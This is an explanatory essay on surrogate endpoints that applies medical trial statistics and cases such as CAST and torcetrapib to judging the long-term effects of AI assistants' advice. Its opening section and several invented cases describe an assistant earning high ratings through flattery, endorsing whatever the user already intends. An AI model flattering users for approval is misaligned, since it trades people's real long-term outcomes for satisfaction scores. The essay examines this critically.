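# Surrogate endpoints for the long-term consequences of following AI advice

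## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why would judging AI advice call for one?

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome when someone judges a treatment, a programme or an adviser. The term is from medicine, where a trial of a heart drug may record blood pressure after a few weeks because any effect on heart attacks takes years to measure. Judging AI advice raises the same difficulty because people ask assistants about decisions whose results arrive late. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) reported that 1 billion people used its assistant each week, and listed advice and complex decisions among the uses. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, and narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users. In roughly 6% of those, users asked what they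 personally should do. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%.

For example, suppose a clerk who has worked at the same firm for six years asks an assistant whether to leave, and the assistant recommends leaving. Whether that was good advice depends on facts that become known at very different times.

| When | What someone could measure | Where the figure comes from |
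|---|---|---|
| At once | A rating of the advice | The clerk's thumbs up or down, or an evaluator reading the exchange |
| Within weeks | Whether the clerk resigned | The clerk's own report, or a payroll record |
| Within months | Whether the clerk has work, and on what terms | A survey, or employment records |
| After years | Earnings, savings, life satisfaction | Tax and bank records, repeated surveys |

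The bottom row holds the long-term outcomes, which are the results that matter in the end. Any row above it could serve as a surrogate, though some are easier to justify than others. Data become much harder to collect further down the table. Claude's users see thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every response, so ratings take almost no effort to gather. Learning whether the clerk resigned requires contacting the clerk again because, as Anthropic acknowledges, chat transcripts don't show how people acted afterwards.

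### What it means for advice to have an effect

Suppose the clerk leaves, and five years later earns more and is content. The advice may still not have helped. Without it, the clerk might have resigned that spring anyway, or might have stayed and won a promotion. The effect of the advice is the difference between how the clerk's life went and how it would have gone without the advice, and only the first can be observed.

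Researchers therefore settle for an average. If Y(1) is a person's long-term outcome with the advice and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, the average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean of that difference over everyone in the group. Researchers must also specify what "without it" means, because the effect depends on whether the alternative is no advice, a friend's advice, or a rival assistant's advice.

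Comparing people who resigned with people who stayed does not give this average. Someone with a year's wages in the bank is more likely to resign and also more likely to be doing well later, whether or not resigning helps. Savings are a confounder, a factor that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, so the two groups match on average in savings, temperament and any other confounders, including those nobody recorded.

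Levitt (2016) came close to running such a trial on resignations, with a coin as the adviser. *Heads or Tails* describes a website that invited people stuck on a decision to let a virtual coin toss settle it. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses over about a year. Of the questions that outside raters had classed as important, "Should I quit my job?" was the most popular, with 2,186 tosses. Heads generally meant making the change. Surveys two and six months later asked people what they had done and how happy they were on a scale of 1 to 10.

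On important questions, people who made a change reported being about one point happier than people who did not. But they were also younger, poorer, less educated and less often married, and probably differed in ways no survey captured. Comparing people who got heads with people who got tails avoids this problem. The coin had a modest influence on what people did. At two months, 56% of actions on important questions matched the toss, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had ignored it. A change was therefore about 12 percentage points more common after heads than after tails.

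Levitt then estimates the effect of acting by dividing one difference by another:

effect of making the change = (mean happiness after heads − mean happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Using invented figures, suppose the heads group ended up 0.12 points happier on average. Only 12 in every 100 people acted differently because of the coin, so those 12 must account for the whole gap by gaining an average of one point each. In the actual data, the estimate for important decisions was positive at two months but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. At six months it was large, about one standard deviation of reported happiness, and the estimated gain from quitting a job was also large.

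The numerator of that fraction is the effect of being told to change, and the whole fraction is the effect of changing. A company choosing between two assistants mostly needs the numerator, because it controls the advice but not what users do with it. The division is also valid only if the toss affects happiness solely through the decision, which is much more plausible for a coin than for a chatbot. A long conversation could calm the clerk or improve the resignation letter, and so change how things turn out even if the decision stays the same.

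An average effect also depends on whose outcomes are averaged. Levitt points out that forcing 500 of 1,000 randomly chosen married couples to divorce would give an average treatment effect of little interest, since most of those couples had no thought of separating. The useful figure is the effect on people who are undecided, as people who ask an assistant whether to resign presumably are. Levitt's volunteers were not typical even of undecided people. Most came through media connected with his Freakonomics books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many also dropped out, with completed surveys falling from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six.

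### Predicting an outcome and standing in for it

Many early measurements predict how the clerk will be doing in five years. The clerk's savings on the day of the question would predict it fairly well, but they are useless for judging the advice because nothing the assistant wrote could have changed them.

Medicine has separate names for measurements that predict an outcome and measurements that replace it. The glossary of the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) says that a prognostic biomarker identifies how likely a patient is to suffer some event, while a surrogate endpoint substitutes in a trial for "a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions, or survives". A measurement has to meet a much higher standard to serve as a surrogate endpoint. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) lists several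 uses for biomarkers, such as grouping patients and adjusting their therapy, and treats replacing the outcome in a comparison of treatments as a separate goal with its own standard of evidence.

A made-up example shows how a good predictor of an outcome can fail as a replacement for it. Suppose that among thousands of people who asked for career advice in the past, those who gave it a thumbs up averaged 7 out of 10 for life satisfaction five years later, and those who gave it a thumbs down averaged 6. The rating clearly predicts later satisfaction. A company then tests two assistants, and 50% of assistant A's users give a thumbs up, compared with 80% of assistant B's. If the past averages also applied to these users, A's would average 6.5 in five years and B's 6.8, so B looks better by 0.3 points.

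That forecast holds only if B's extra approval comes with whatever made approving users do well in the past. The approving users in the old records may have had easier problems, in which case pleasing more people would not improve their outcomes. Or B may earn its approval by endorsing whatever the user was already inclined to do, as in Anthropic's example of a model assuring someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". B's users could then end up worse off than A's, even though the old correlation between ratings and satisfaction is real.

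So the evidence has to concern effects. According to the international drug-testing guidance that *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises, the case for a surrogate depends on a plausible biological link, on a record of predicting the outcome, and on trials in which treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to treatment effects on the outcome. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (2025) sets the bar for regulators higher still: the effect on the marker must fully capture the effect on the outcome. (The statistician Ross Prentice, whom Buyse credits with the first formal definition, turned this idea into a testable criterion.)

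American regulators grade surrogates by how much of this evidence exists. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good rationale but not enough trial data, and a candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A thumbs up for career advice is a candidate until somebody compares changes in thumbs-up ratings with what later happens to people.

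### Assistants change faster than lives do

The need for a surrogate is pressing because ChatGPT's models are replaced too quickly for anyone to wait a decade and see how their advice turns out. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.3 Instant in March, and by May GPT-5.5 Instant had replaced it as the default model, as Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reported. In August, OpenAI moved free users again, to a version of GPT-5.6 named Luna, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

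GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July 2026, according to Notebookcheck (2026). OpenAI will withdraw it from ChatGPT on 23 December and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). The two dates are 167 days apart, or about five and a half months.

The coin experiment's follow-up was short by the standards of a career, but even that can outlast a model's availability. If someone had begun the same experiment with GPT-5.6 as the adviser on the day of its release, the first six-month surveys would fall due on 9 January 2027, seventeen days after the model's withdrawal. The two-month surveys would have come back in time, but Levitt could not yet detect a clear gain at two months. Follow-up is also only part of the delay. Levitt's website opened in January 2013, the working paper appeared in August 2016, and the journal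 accepted the final version, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020), in April 2020.

Most of the outcomes people care about take longer than six months to appear. The clerk's earnings after five years won't be known until 2031, and pension advice given to a thirty-five-year-old can't be fully judged for about three decades. Medicine has the same problem. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020) explains in *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* that a study can quickly establish that a drug lowers blood pressure, but finding out whether it prevents heart attacks can take years. The institute adds that studies using surrogates also need fewer participants, because heart attacks are rare, while blood pressure can be measured in everyone. The same is true of advice, since few people go bankrupt after resigning but any user can leave a rating.

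Results that arrive after a model has been replaced apply only partly to its successor, because successors give different advice. Help Net Security reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI found answers with at least one factual error to be about 62% less common from Luna than from the GPT-5.5 model it replaced. Anthropic measured half as much sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI altered the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses in February, so a trial would have to record the date of each conversation as well as the model's name.

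Retiring models also interferes with the research. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies as a result. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and hopes to reopen past models to the public at some point. That would help researchers reconstruct what an old model advised, but they would still have to wait just as long to learn how the advice turned out.

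Some evidence that arrives late is still useful after the adviser is gone. Levitt's result would be just as informative if the coin no longer existed, because it is about what happens when people who are unsure about resigning do resign. Findings like this can inform how any future assistant answers the clerk, but they cannot settle which of two current assistants gives better advice, a decision companies now face every few months.

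### Two ways to be wrong, and the price of waiting

The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care notes that a treatment can change the surrogate without changing the outcome that matters, or change that outcome without changing the surrogate. Relying on the surrogate alone can therefore lead people to accept a treatment that doesn't improve the outcome or reject one that does.

A company that judges AI advice by user ratings can make two mistakes. One is to adopt harmful advice. An assistant that encourages every resignation may get excellent ratings, and the company would then release it to everyone. The harm would appear years later, among people who couldn't trace it to a conversation. The other mistake is to reject good advice. An assistant that tells a clerk not to quit before getting another offer may annoy the clerk and score badly, even though its users end up better off.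 This second mistake is harder to notice because a discarded model has no new users whose later lives could reveal the mistake.

The coin tosses contain hints of both. Anyone who judged the instruction to make an important change by happiness at two months would have found no clear benefit and might have dropped it, four months before a large benefit appeared. For dieting, the gain was significant at two months but small and insignificant at six, though Levitt warns that estimates for single questions are imprecise, so this result is more an illustration than a finding. In the published version, Levitt reports that being told to change left people more satisfied with their choice across all kinds of decision, but the evidence that it made them happier was strong only for important ones. Asking the clerk whether they decided well is evidently a different measurement from asking how their life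 is.

Refusing every surrogate can also do harm. When the first HIV drugs came up for approval, studies had shown that they raised the number of immune cells in the blood, which falls as the disease advances, but no study had yet shown that fewer patients developed AIDS or died. According to the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, regulators approved the drugs anyway because the disease moved fast and patients had no alternative. American rules now cover such cases through "accelerated approval", and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that manufacturers have had to run confirmatory trials afterwards.

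Assistants differ from drugs in a way that strengthens the case for some surrogate. A drug regulator who waits for better evidence keeps the drug off the market in the meantime, but nobody holds back an assistant until the five-year results on career advice come in. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and within a week Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported users' complaints that it was worse than the model it would replace. People will form early verdicts like these whether or not anyone has checked them against later outcomes, and companies will choose between models using some early measurement.

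## When does a short-term measure predict a long-term effect?

A company that must choose between AI assistants on an early measurement needs to know when the assistant that does better early will also do better later. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave a formal answer that statisticians have debated ever since. Under its definition, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. This is a fairly weak requirement, because the surrogate only has to show whether the treatment affects the outcome, not how large the effect is.

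### The Prentice criterion

To make the definition checkable, Prentice required the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. Let Z be the treatment (1 for people who got the assistant's advice, 0 for people who didn't), S the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome. The criterion is then

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In words, once the surrogate is known, knowing who was treated says nothing more about the outcome. Take everyone who reported a satisfaction of 7 out of 10 one month after asking for advice. If those who used the assistant are doing as well five years later as those who didn't, and the same is true at every other score, the criterion holds. (Prentice wrote it for rates of illness over time. The simpler notation follows Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*.)

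The criterion works because each group's outcome is an average over its surrogate scores:

P(Y | Z) = sum over all scores s of P(Y | s, Z) × P(s | Z)

The criterion removes Z from the first factor. If the treatment also leaves the scores unchanged, Z drops out of the second factor, and the right-hand side no longer depends on the treatment. So a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the outcome. We can infer a changed outcome from a changed surrogate only if the surrogate also predicts the outcome. Otherwise, the treatment could change scores that are unrelated to the outcome.

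Even then, a treatment can change the surrogate without changing how many people have the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) show this with made-up data in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. Their surrogate has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of people go on to have the outcome. The treated group of 500 has 200 fewer people in the middle level than the untreated group of 500, and 100 more at each end. Yet 280 people in each group have the outcome. Prentice had excluded treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out like this, and thought the exclusion was usually harmless. It may be less harmless for advice, since it is easy to imagine an assistant that delights some people and infuriates others.

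A surrogate may also work only for particular treatments. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs. By the same reasoning, satisfaction at one month might be adequate for comparing two versions of the same assistant but useless for comparing an assistant with a human careers adviser.

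The criterion is hard to meet, as Prentice showed with breast cancer screening. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis run almost no risk of dying of the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis run the same risk whether or not they were screened. These requirements conflict. Using resignation as a surrogate for the clerk's later earnings raises the same problem. Clerks who resigned after consulting the assistant would have to fare the same as clerks who resigned without it. An assistant that persuaded people to secure another offer first would violate the criterion, because the clerks it helped would fare better after resigning.

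Checking the criterion requires data on both the surrogate and the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs used a trial of interferon in 190 patients who were losing their sight, and asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could replace losing three lines by one year. Interferon turned out to be harmful, with 54% of patients on it losing three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. Among patients who had already lost two lines at six months, the figures were 81% and 79%. Among the rest, they were 9 out of 40 (about 23%) and 9 out of 65 (about 14%). Chance could easily produce that second difference, and Buyse and Molenberghs treat the criterion as satisfied. But the criterion requires that there be no difference, and with so few patients, chance could also hide a real one, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the criterion holds.

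### Why correlation is not enough

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a treatment's effect on a surrogate may not predict its effect on the outcome, even when the two are perfectly correlated within each group of a trial. On a graph of outcome against surrogate, each group's points then lie exactly on a straight line, but the two groups can have different lines. If the treated group's line is steeper, that group can have a lower average on the surrogate and a higher average on the outcome than the control group. The Prentice criterion amounts to requiring that the two lines coincide.

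The paper uses adenomas, bowel growths that sometimes turn into cancer, to show how a treatment can change the relationship between a short-term measure and a long-term outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 in every 100 untreated people have an adenoma and that 3 of the 30 adenomas are the dangerous kind. A drug that removes 10 harmless ones cuts adenomas by a third but prevents no cancer. The remaining adenomas are more dangerous on average, because 3 in 20 are the dangerous kind instead of 3 in 30. A trial of the drug finasteride had a similar result, in which fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer but a larger fraction had the high-grade form.

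Satisfaction with advice could be just as mixed a measure. An assistant that wins approval by flattery raises the average satisfaction score, but each point of satisfaction then predicts less long-term benefit.

### Fleming and DeMets's causal diagrams

In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed the ways a surrogate can fail. DeMets later reproduced the diagrams in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*. Each diagram has arrows from a disease to a surrogate and a clinical outcome, and the failures differ in where the treatment enters the diagram. The table pairs each failure with a possible counterpart in advice.

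| Arrangement | In medicine | In advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The disease leads to the outcome through the surrogate, and the treatment acts on that path | Advice changes later life only by changing satisfaction at one month |
| Surrogate off the causal path | The disease produces the surrogate and the outcome separately | A solved problem brings both a good rating and a good year, while flattery brings only the rating |
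| Several paths, one treated | The treatment affects only the path that runs through the surrogate | Advice lifts the clerk's mood and leaves the clerk's debts as they were |
| Treatment misses the surrogate | The treatment works by a route that the surrogate is not on, or barely registers | Advice to pay into a pension pays off at 65 and does nothing for satisfaction at one month |
| Effects outside the disease | The treatment also acts on the outcome by mechanisms unrelated to the disease | The clerk starts asking the assistant about everything and stops asking friends |

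These arrangements produce different mistakes. A company rejects good advice when the treatment works without changing the surrogate, and adopts advice that does nothing for the long-term outcome when the surrogate is off the causal path. Effects outside the disease are the most dangerous because a treatment can improve the surrogate and still do harm, as with the heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate.

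To draw the diagram, whoever proposes a surrogate has to name the other routes by which the treatment might act, which calculating a correlation coefficient doesn't require. Drawing the diagrams doesn't show which one is true, and they treat everyone as responding in the same way.

### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

Few surrogates could capture an effect completely, so Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much they capture:

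proportion explained = 1 − (treatment effect after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ treatment effect before adjusting)

Adjusting for the surrogate means comparing treated and untreated people who have the same surrogate value. The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate is 1 if adjustment removes the whole effect, as it does when the Prentice criterion holds, and 0 if adjustment leaves the effect unchanged.

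Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. After the first year, 6.9% of the men on the drug and 8.8% of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. In their statistical model, the drug's effect was −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol at one year reduced it to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect. But the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 7% to 591%, which Freedman and colleagues conceded was too wide to be informative.

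The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the treatment effect, which was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated how much stronger the effect would have to be, assuming the surrogate really explains all of it. With an effect four times its standard error, a study would have up to a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only about a 25% chance of showing that it explains three-quarters. Even at eight times the standard error, the chance of showing three-quarters is at most 73%. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that the method needs a "massively significant" treatment effect, which is rare. In Levitt's coin experiment, the two-month gain from making important changes was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a proportion explained computed from that result would have been worthless.

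The estimated share of an effect that a short-term measure explains also depends on the scale used for risk. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the same data yield 50% on the log odds scale and 73% on the excess odds scale, and often nothing in the data favours either scale. Measurement error biases the estimate downward. A man's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next, so adjusting for a single reading removes too little of the effect, even if his true cholesterol level explains all of it. One answer to a satisfaction question surely varies at least as much.

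A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the proportion still wouldn't be a true share, because it can be negative or exceed 100%. The invented cases below include proportions of −200% and 400%.

### Three invented cases

The figures in these cases are invented. In each case, a company gives an assistant to a random half of a group of people facing a decision. The surrogate is satisfaction one month later, and the long-term outcome is life satisfaction after five years, both on a scale of 0 to 10.

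Suppose first that the assistant has a direct effect, meaning one that does not pass through the surrogate. Each point of satisfaction at one month adds 0.4 points to life satisfaction at five years. The assistant adds 0.5 points at one month, so the company forecasts a gain of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But people with an assistant also stop taking advice from friends, who knew them better. This lowers their life satisfaction at five years by 0.3 points, so the true effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

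The company would have seen no warning sign at one month. Early and late satisfaction could be perfectly correlated within each group, but at the same level of early satisfaction, late satisfaction would be 0.3 points lower in the assistant group than in the other. The proportion explained would be 1 − (−0.3 ÷ −0.1), or −200%.

How much this matters depends on the comparison. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the point with toxic drugs: if the toxicity has nothing to do with the surrogate, a better surrogate can still predict better survival, but if toxicity rises along with the benefit, it may not. Suppose a rival assistant adds 0.8 points at one month. If it displaces friends at the same cost of 0.3, its true effect is 0.32 − 0.3 = +0.02, and the company is right to prefer it. If people drop their friends in proportion to how much they like the assistant, the cost becomes 0.48 and the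 true effect −0.16. The more satisfying assistant is then the worse one. (Whether better surrogates go with better outcomes across many such comparisons is the question of trial-level association.)

In the case of a common cause, the assistant displaces nobody, but cheerful people report more satisfaction at both one month and five years. In the old records, people one point apart at one month are 0.4 points apart at five years, mostly because they differ in temperament. Raising a given person's satisfaction at one month by one point raises it at five years by only 0.1. The company again forecasts 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the true effect is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

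This case also shows why adjusting for a surrogate can mislead. Compare people who report a 7 at one month with the assistant and people who report a 7 without it. The assistant raised the first group's scores, so on average they have less cheerful temperaments and will be less satisfied in five years. With these figures, the gap is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. An analyst would probably read it as a harmful direct effect, although the assistant's whole effect passes through satisfaction. The proportion explained is then calculated as 1 − (−0.15 ÷ 0.05), or 400%, when it should be 100%. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that comparing people who happen to share a surrogate value is not equivalent to fixing that value by experiment.

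The Prentice criterion can also hold when most of the benefit bypasses the surrogate. If this assistant also had a direct benefit of 0.15, three-quarters of the total, the two distortions would cancel. Equally satisfied people would then fare equally well with or without the assistant, as the criterion requires, and the forecast of 0.2 would be correct. So the criterion can justify a forecast without establishing how the treatment works, but a forecast that depends on such a coincidence could easily fail for the next assistant.

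Even without a direct effect or a common cause, short-term satisfaction can mislead the company if the assistant affects users differently. In one example, half of the users have already made up their minds. The assistant's encouragement raises their satisfaction by 1 point but doesn't change their five-year outcome. The other half are undecided, and the assistant lowers their satisfaction by 0.4 points. For them, each one-point change in satisfaction at one month changes the five-year outcome by 0.5 points, so their outcome falls by 0.2. Averaged over all users, satisfaction rises by (1 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.3 points, while the outcome falls by 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1.

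A company that knew the average value of a point, 0.25, would forecast a gain of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The mistake is to multiply two averages when the people whose satisfaction rose are not the people for whom satisfaction matters. The correct calculation is

average effect on the outcome = average change × average value of a point + covariance of the two

The covariance measures whether the changes were larger among people for whom a point adds more to the long-term outcome. Here it is −0.175, and adding it to +0.075 gives −0.1.

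### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia coined the term "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) for cases where a treatment raises the surrogate, and raising the surrogate is itself good for the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet formal criteria other statisticians had proposed. The opposite error is also possible. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) lists four combinations of signs, including one in which a treatment lowers a beneficial surrogate and still improves the outcome. For example, an assistant's sound advice could lower the clerk's satisfaction and still improve the outcome.

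The displaced friends and the uneven effects are both examples of the paradox. The temperament case isn't, because its forecast has the right sign, though it is four times too large. The forecast would have the wrong sign if each induced point of satisfaction lowered people's later outcome by 0.1, perhaps by making them complacent. The old records would still show +0.4 per point, so the company would forecast +0.2 and get −0.05. Chen and colleagues' definition excludes this reversal because the surrogate's own effect is negative. A looser definition, which requires only that the surrogate and the outcome be positively associated, includes it. The looser definition is more relevant to a company because old records contain associations. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive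 association does not in general guarantee that the treatment affects the surrogate and the outcome in the same direction.

Some conditions do rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, which for the assistant would read as follows:

- Within each group, people with higher satisfaction at one month have better prospects at five years.
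- For every possible score, at least as large a share of people exceed it with the assistant as without it.
- Among people with the same score, those with the assistant do at least as well at five years as those without it.

The company can and should check the condition about shares after a month, because a higher average doesn't guarantee that it holds. An assistant that raises the average by 0.3 may still leave more people at the bottom of the scale, as in the uneven case. Old records can support the condition about prospects, at least for people without the assistant. The condition about equal scores fails in the case of the displaced friends, and testing it directly requires five-year outcomes for people who used this assistant, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

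The alternative is to borrow evidence from earlier assistants, assuming that the surrogate relates to the outcome in the same way for the new one (the comparability assumption). *A Distributionally Robust Framework* cites 2025 work by Hsiao and colleagues on how the paradox changes when such cross-study assumptions fail by a controlled amount. It also cites bounds by Ma and colleagues on the proportion of individuals for whom a favourable surrogate masks harm. There could be many such users even if the assistant is beneficial on average.

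### Which failures could more early measurements repair?

Prentice thought additional measurements could make some poor surrogates usable. Cancer recurrence, for example, may be a poor surrogate for death if the treatments being compared lead to recurrences in different parts of the body. Recording the nature of each recurrence and its associated risk would probably solve this. *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates* (Luo, Cai and Geng, 2019) extends the theory, in which a single surrogate has to block the path from treatment to outcome, to several surrogates used together.

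Displaced conversations with friends are the best candidate for this kind of repair. Suppose the company also asks people at one month how often they have talked the decision over with a friend. In this invented example, the assistant group reports 1.5 fewer conversations, and each conversation adds 0.2 points to life satisfaction at five years. The combined forecast is 0.2 − (1.5 × 0.2) = −0.1, which is correct. But someone has to think of friends beforehand, and the older data must include both conversations with friends and later life satisfaction. The 0.2 points per conversation must also be a causal effect. If sociable people have more of these conversations and also happier lives, the new measurement brings back the common-cause problem.

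In the temperament case, the company could measure people's temperament or usual life satisfaction before they get the advice. It could then compare people who started out alike, and the estimated value of a point should fall from 0.4 towards the true 0.1. How far it falls depends on how well the questionnaire captures temperament. Asking more questions about mood at one month would do little, because the answers would mostly reflect temperament again.

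When effects differ between users, the company also needs information about the users. If it asks people beforehand whether they have already decided, it can forecast for each half separately. The forecast is 1 × 0 for the decided and −0.4 × 0.5 for the undecided, which averages to −0.1. Measuring another early outcome would help only if it distinguished satisfaction that affects the long-term outcome from satisfaction that doesn't, as a laboratory might distinguish dangerous adenomas from harmless ones.

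An early measurement cannot detect harm that has not begun and has no early sign. Prentice notes that deaths in the first two years of a trial can substitute for overall deaths only if the treatment does not affect death rates after that. A clerk who lets an AI assistant make every career decision may be content, well paid and in touch with friends at one month, then find in year four that they no longer know how to judge a job offer without it.

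## Which medical surrogates misled, and which held up?

In the late 1980s, American heart specialists discovered a harm that their early measurement had missed. They were treating people who had survived a heart attack. Between 8% and 15% of these patients died within the following year, and about half of those deaths were sudden. Patients with many extra, badly timed heartbeats (ventricular premature beats) were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress these beats.

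### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls the reasoning in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Extra heartbeats meant a higher risk of sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, so the drugs should prevent sudden death. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this basis. Many thought it would be unethical to run a trial because the answer seemed obvious.

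There were reasons to doubt that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. Beta-blockers were the only heart-rhythm drugs that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they do much more than steady the rhythm. Trials of other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, and several had not found even a hint of one. But according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry record *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, most of those trials were small and did not select patients with frequent extra beats, and some may have used the wrong drug or dose. So someone who believed in suppression could reasonably say that nobody had tested it properly.

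CAST, which was meant to be the proper test, began enrolling in June 1987 with a target of 4,400 patients, all with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Before randomisation, everyone went through a run-in, taking a drug openly while doctors looked for one that suppressed the extra beats. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could continue only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 had passed. The trial randomly assigned 1,455 of them to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, and the other 272 to a third drug, moricizine, or its placebo.

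The run-in made the trial a favorable test of the surrogate. Everyone in the trial had already responded to the drugs, so a poor result could not be blamed on a failure to suppress abnormal heartbeats. An equivalent trial of AI advice would recruit only people who were very happy with an assistant, then withdraw it from half of them.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes the trial's monitoring rules, which had a formal boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm.

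The final count, published in 1991, included a few more patients. NEJM Journal Watch gives the totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
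| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Doctors were right that extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. But the surrogate failed the Prentice criterion, which requires it to account for the treatment's whole effect. If it had, patients whose extra beats were suppressed by the drugs should have died no more often than patients whose extra beats had returned. The patients on the drugs died more often, so either the drugs affected survival in some other way or suppressing the beats was itself dangerous. Arrhythmia accounted for 27 of the 37 extra deaths, which fits the idea that the drugs suppressed harmless beats and provoked lethal ones, but the investigators could not establish the mechanism. The trial also doesn't show whether extra beats cause sudden death or are just a sign of a damaged heart.

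More measurements might not have helped much. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal episodes of dangerous heart rhythm were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo, so a doctor tracking any of these would have seen nothing wrong.

The investigators kept testing moricizine, which had not contributed to the excess deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia, who presumably had more to gain. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The investigators stopped this part of the trial too, in August 1991, after calculating that the chance of eventually finding a survival benefit was below 8%.

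### Cholesterol, blood sugar and bone

Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, improved two surrogates. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007), Barter, Caulfield and colleagues gave 15,067 people a statin, and gave half of them torcetrapib as well. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL ("good") cholesterol was up by 72.1% and LDL ("bad") cholesterol was down by 24.9%. But the death rate was 58% higher than on the statin alone, and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. Pfizer ended the trial in December 2006, when 82 people had died with torcetrapib and 51 without it. A month earlier, the trial's safety board had seen no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

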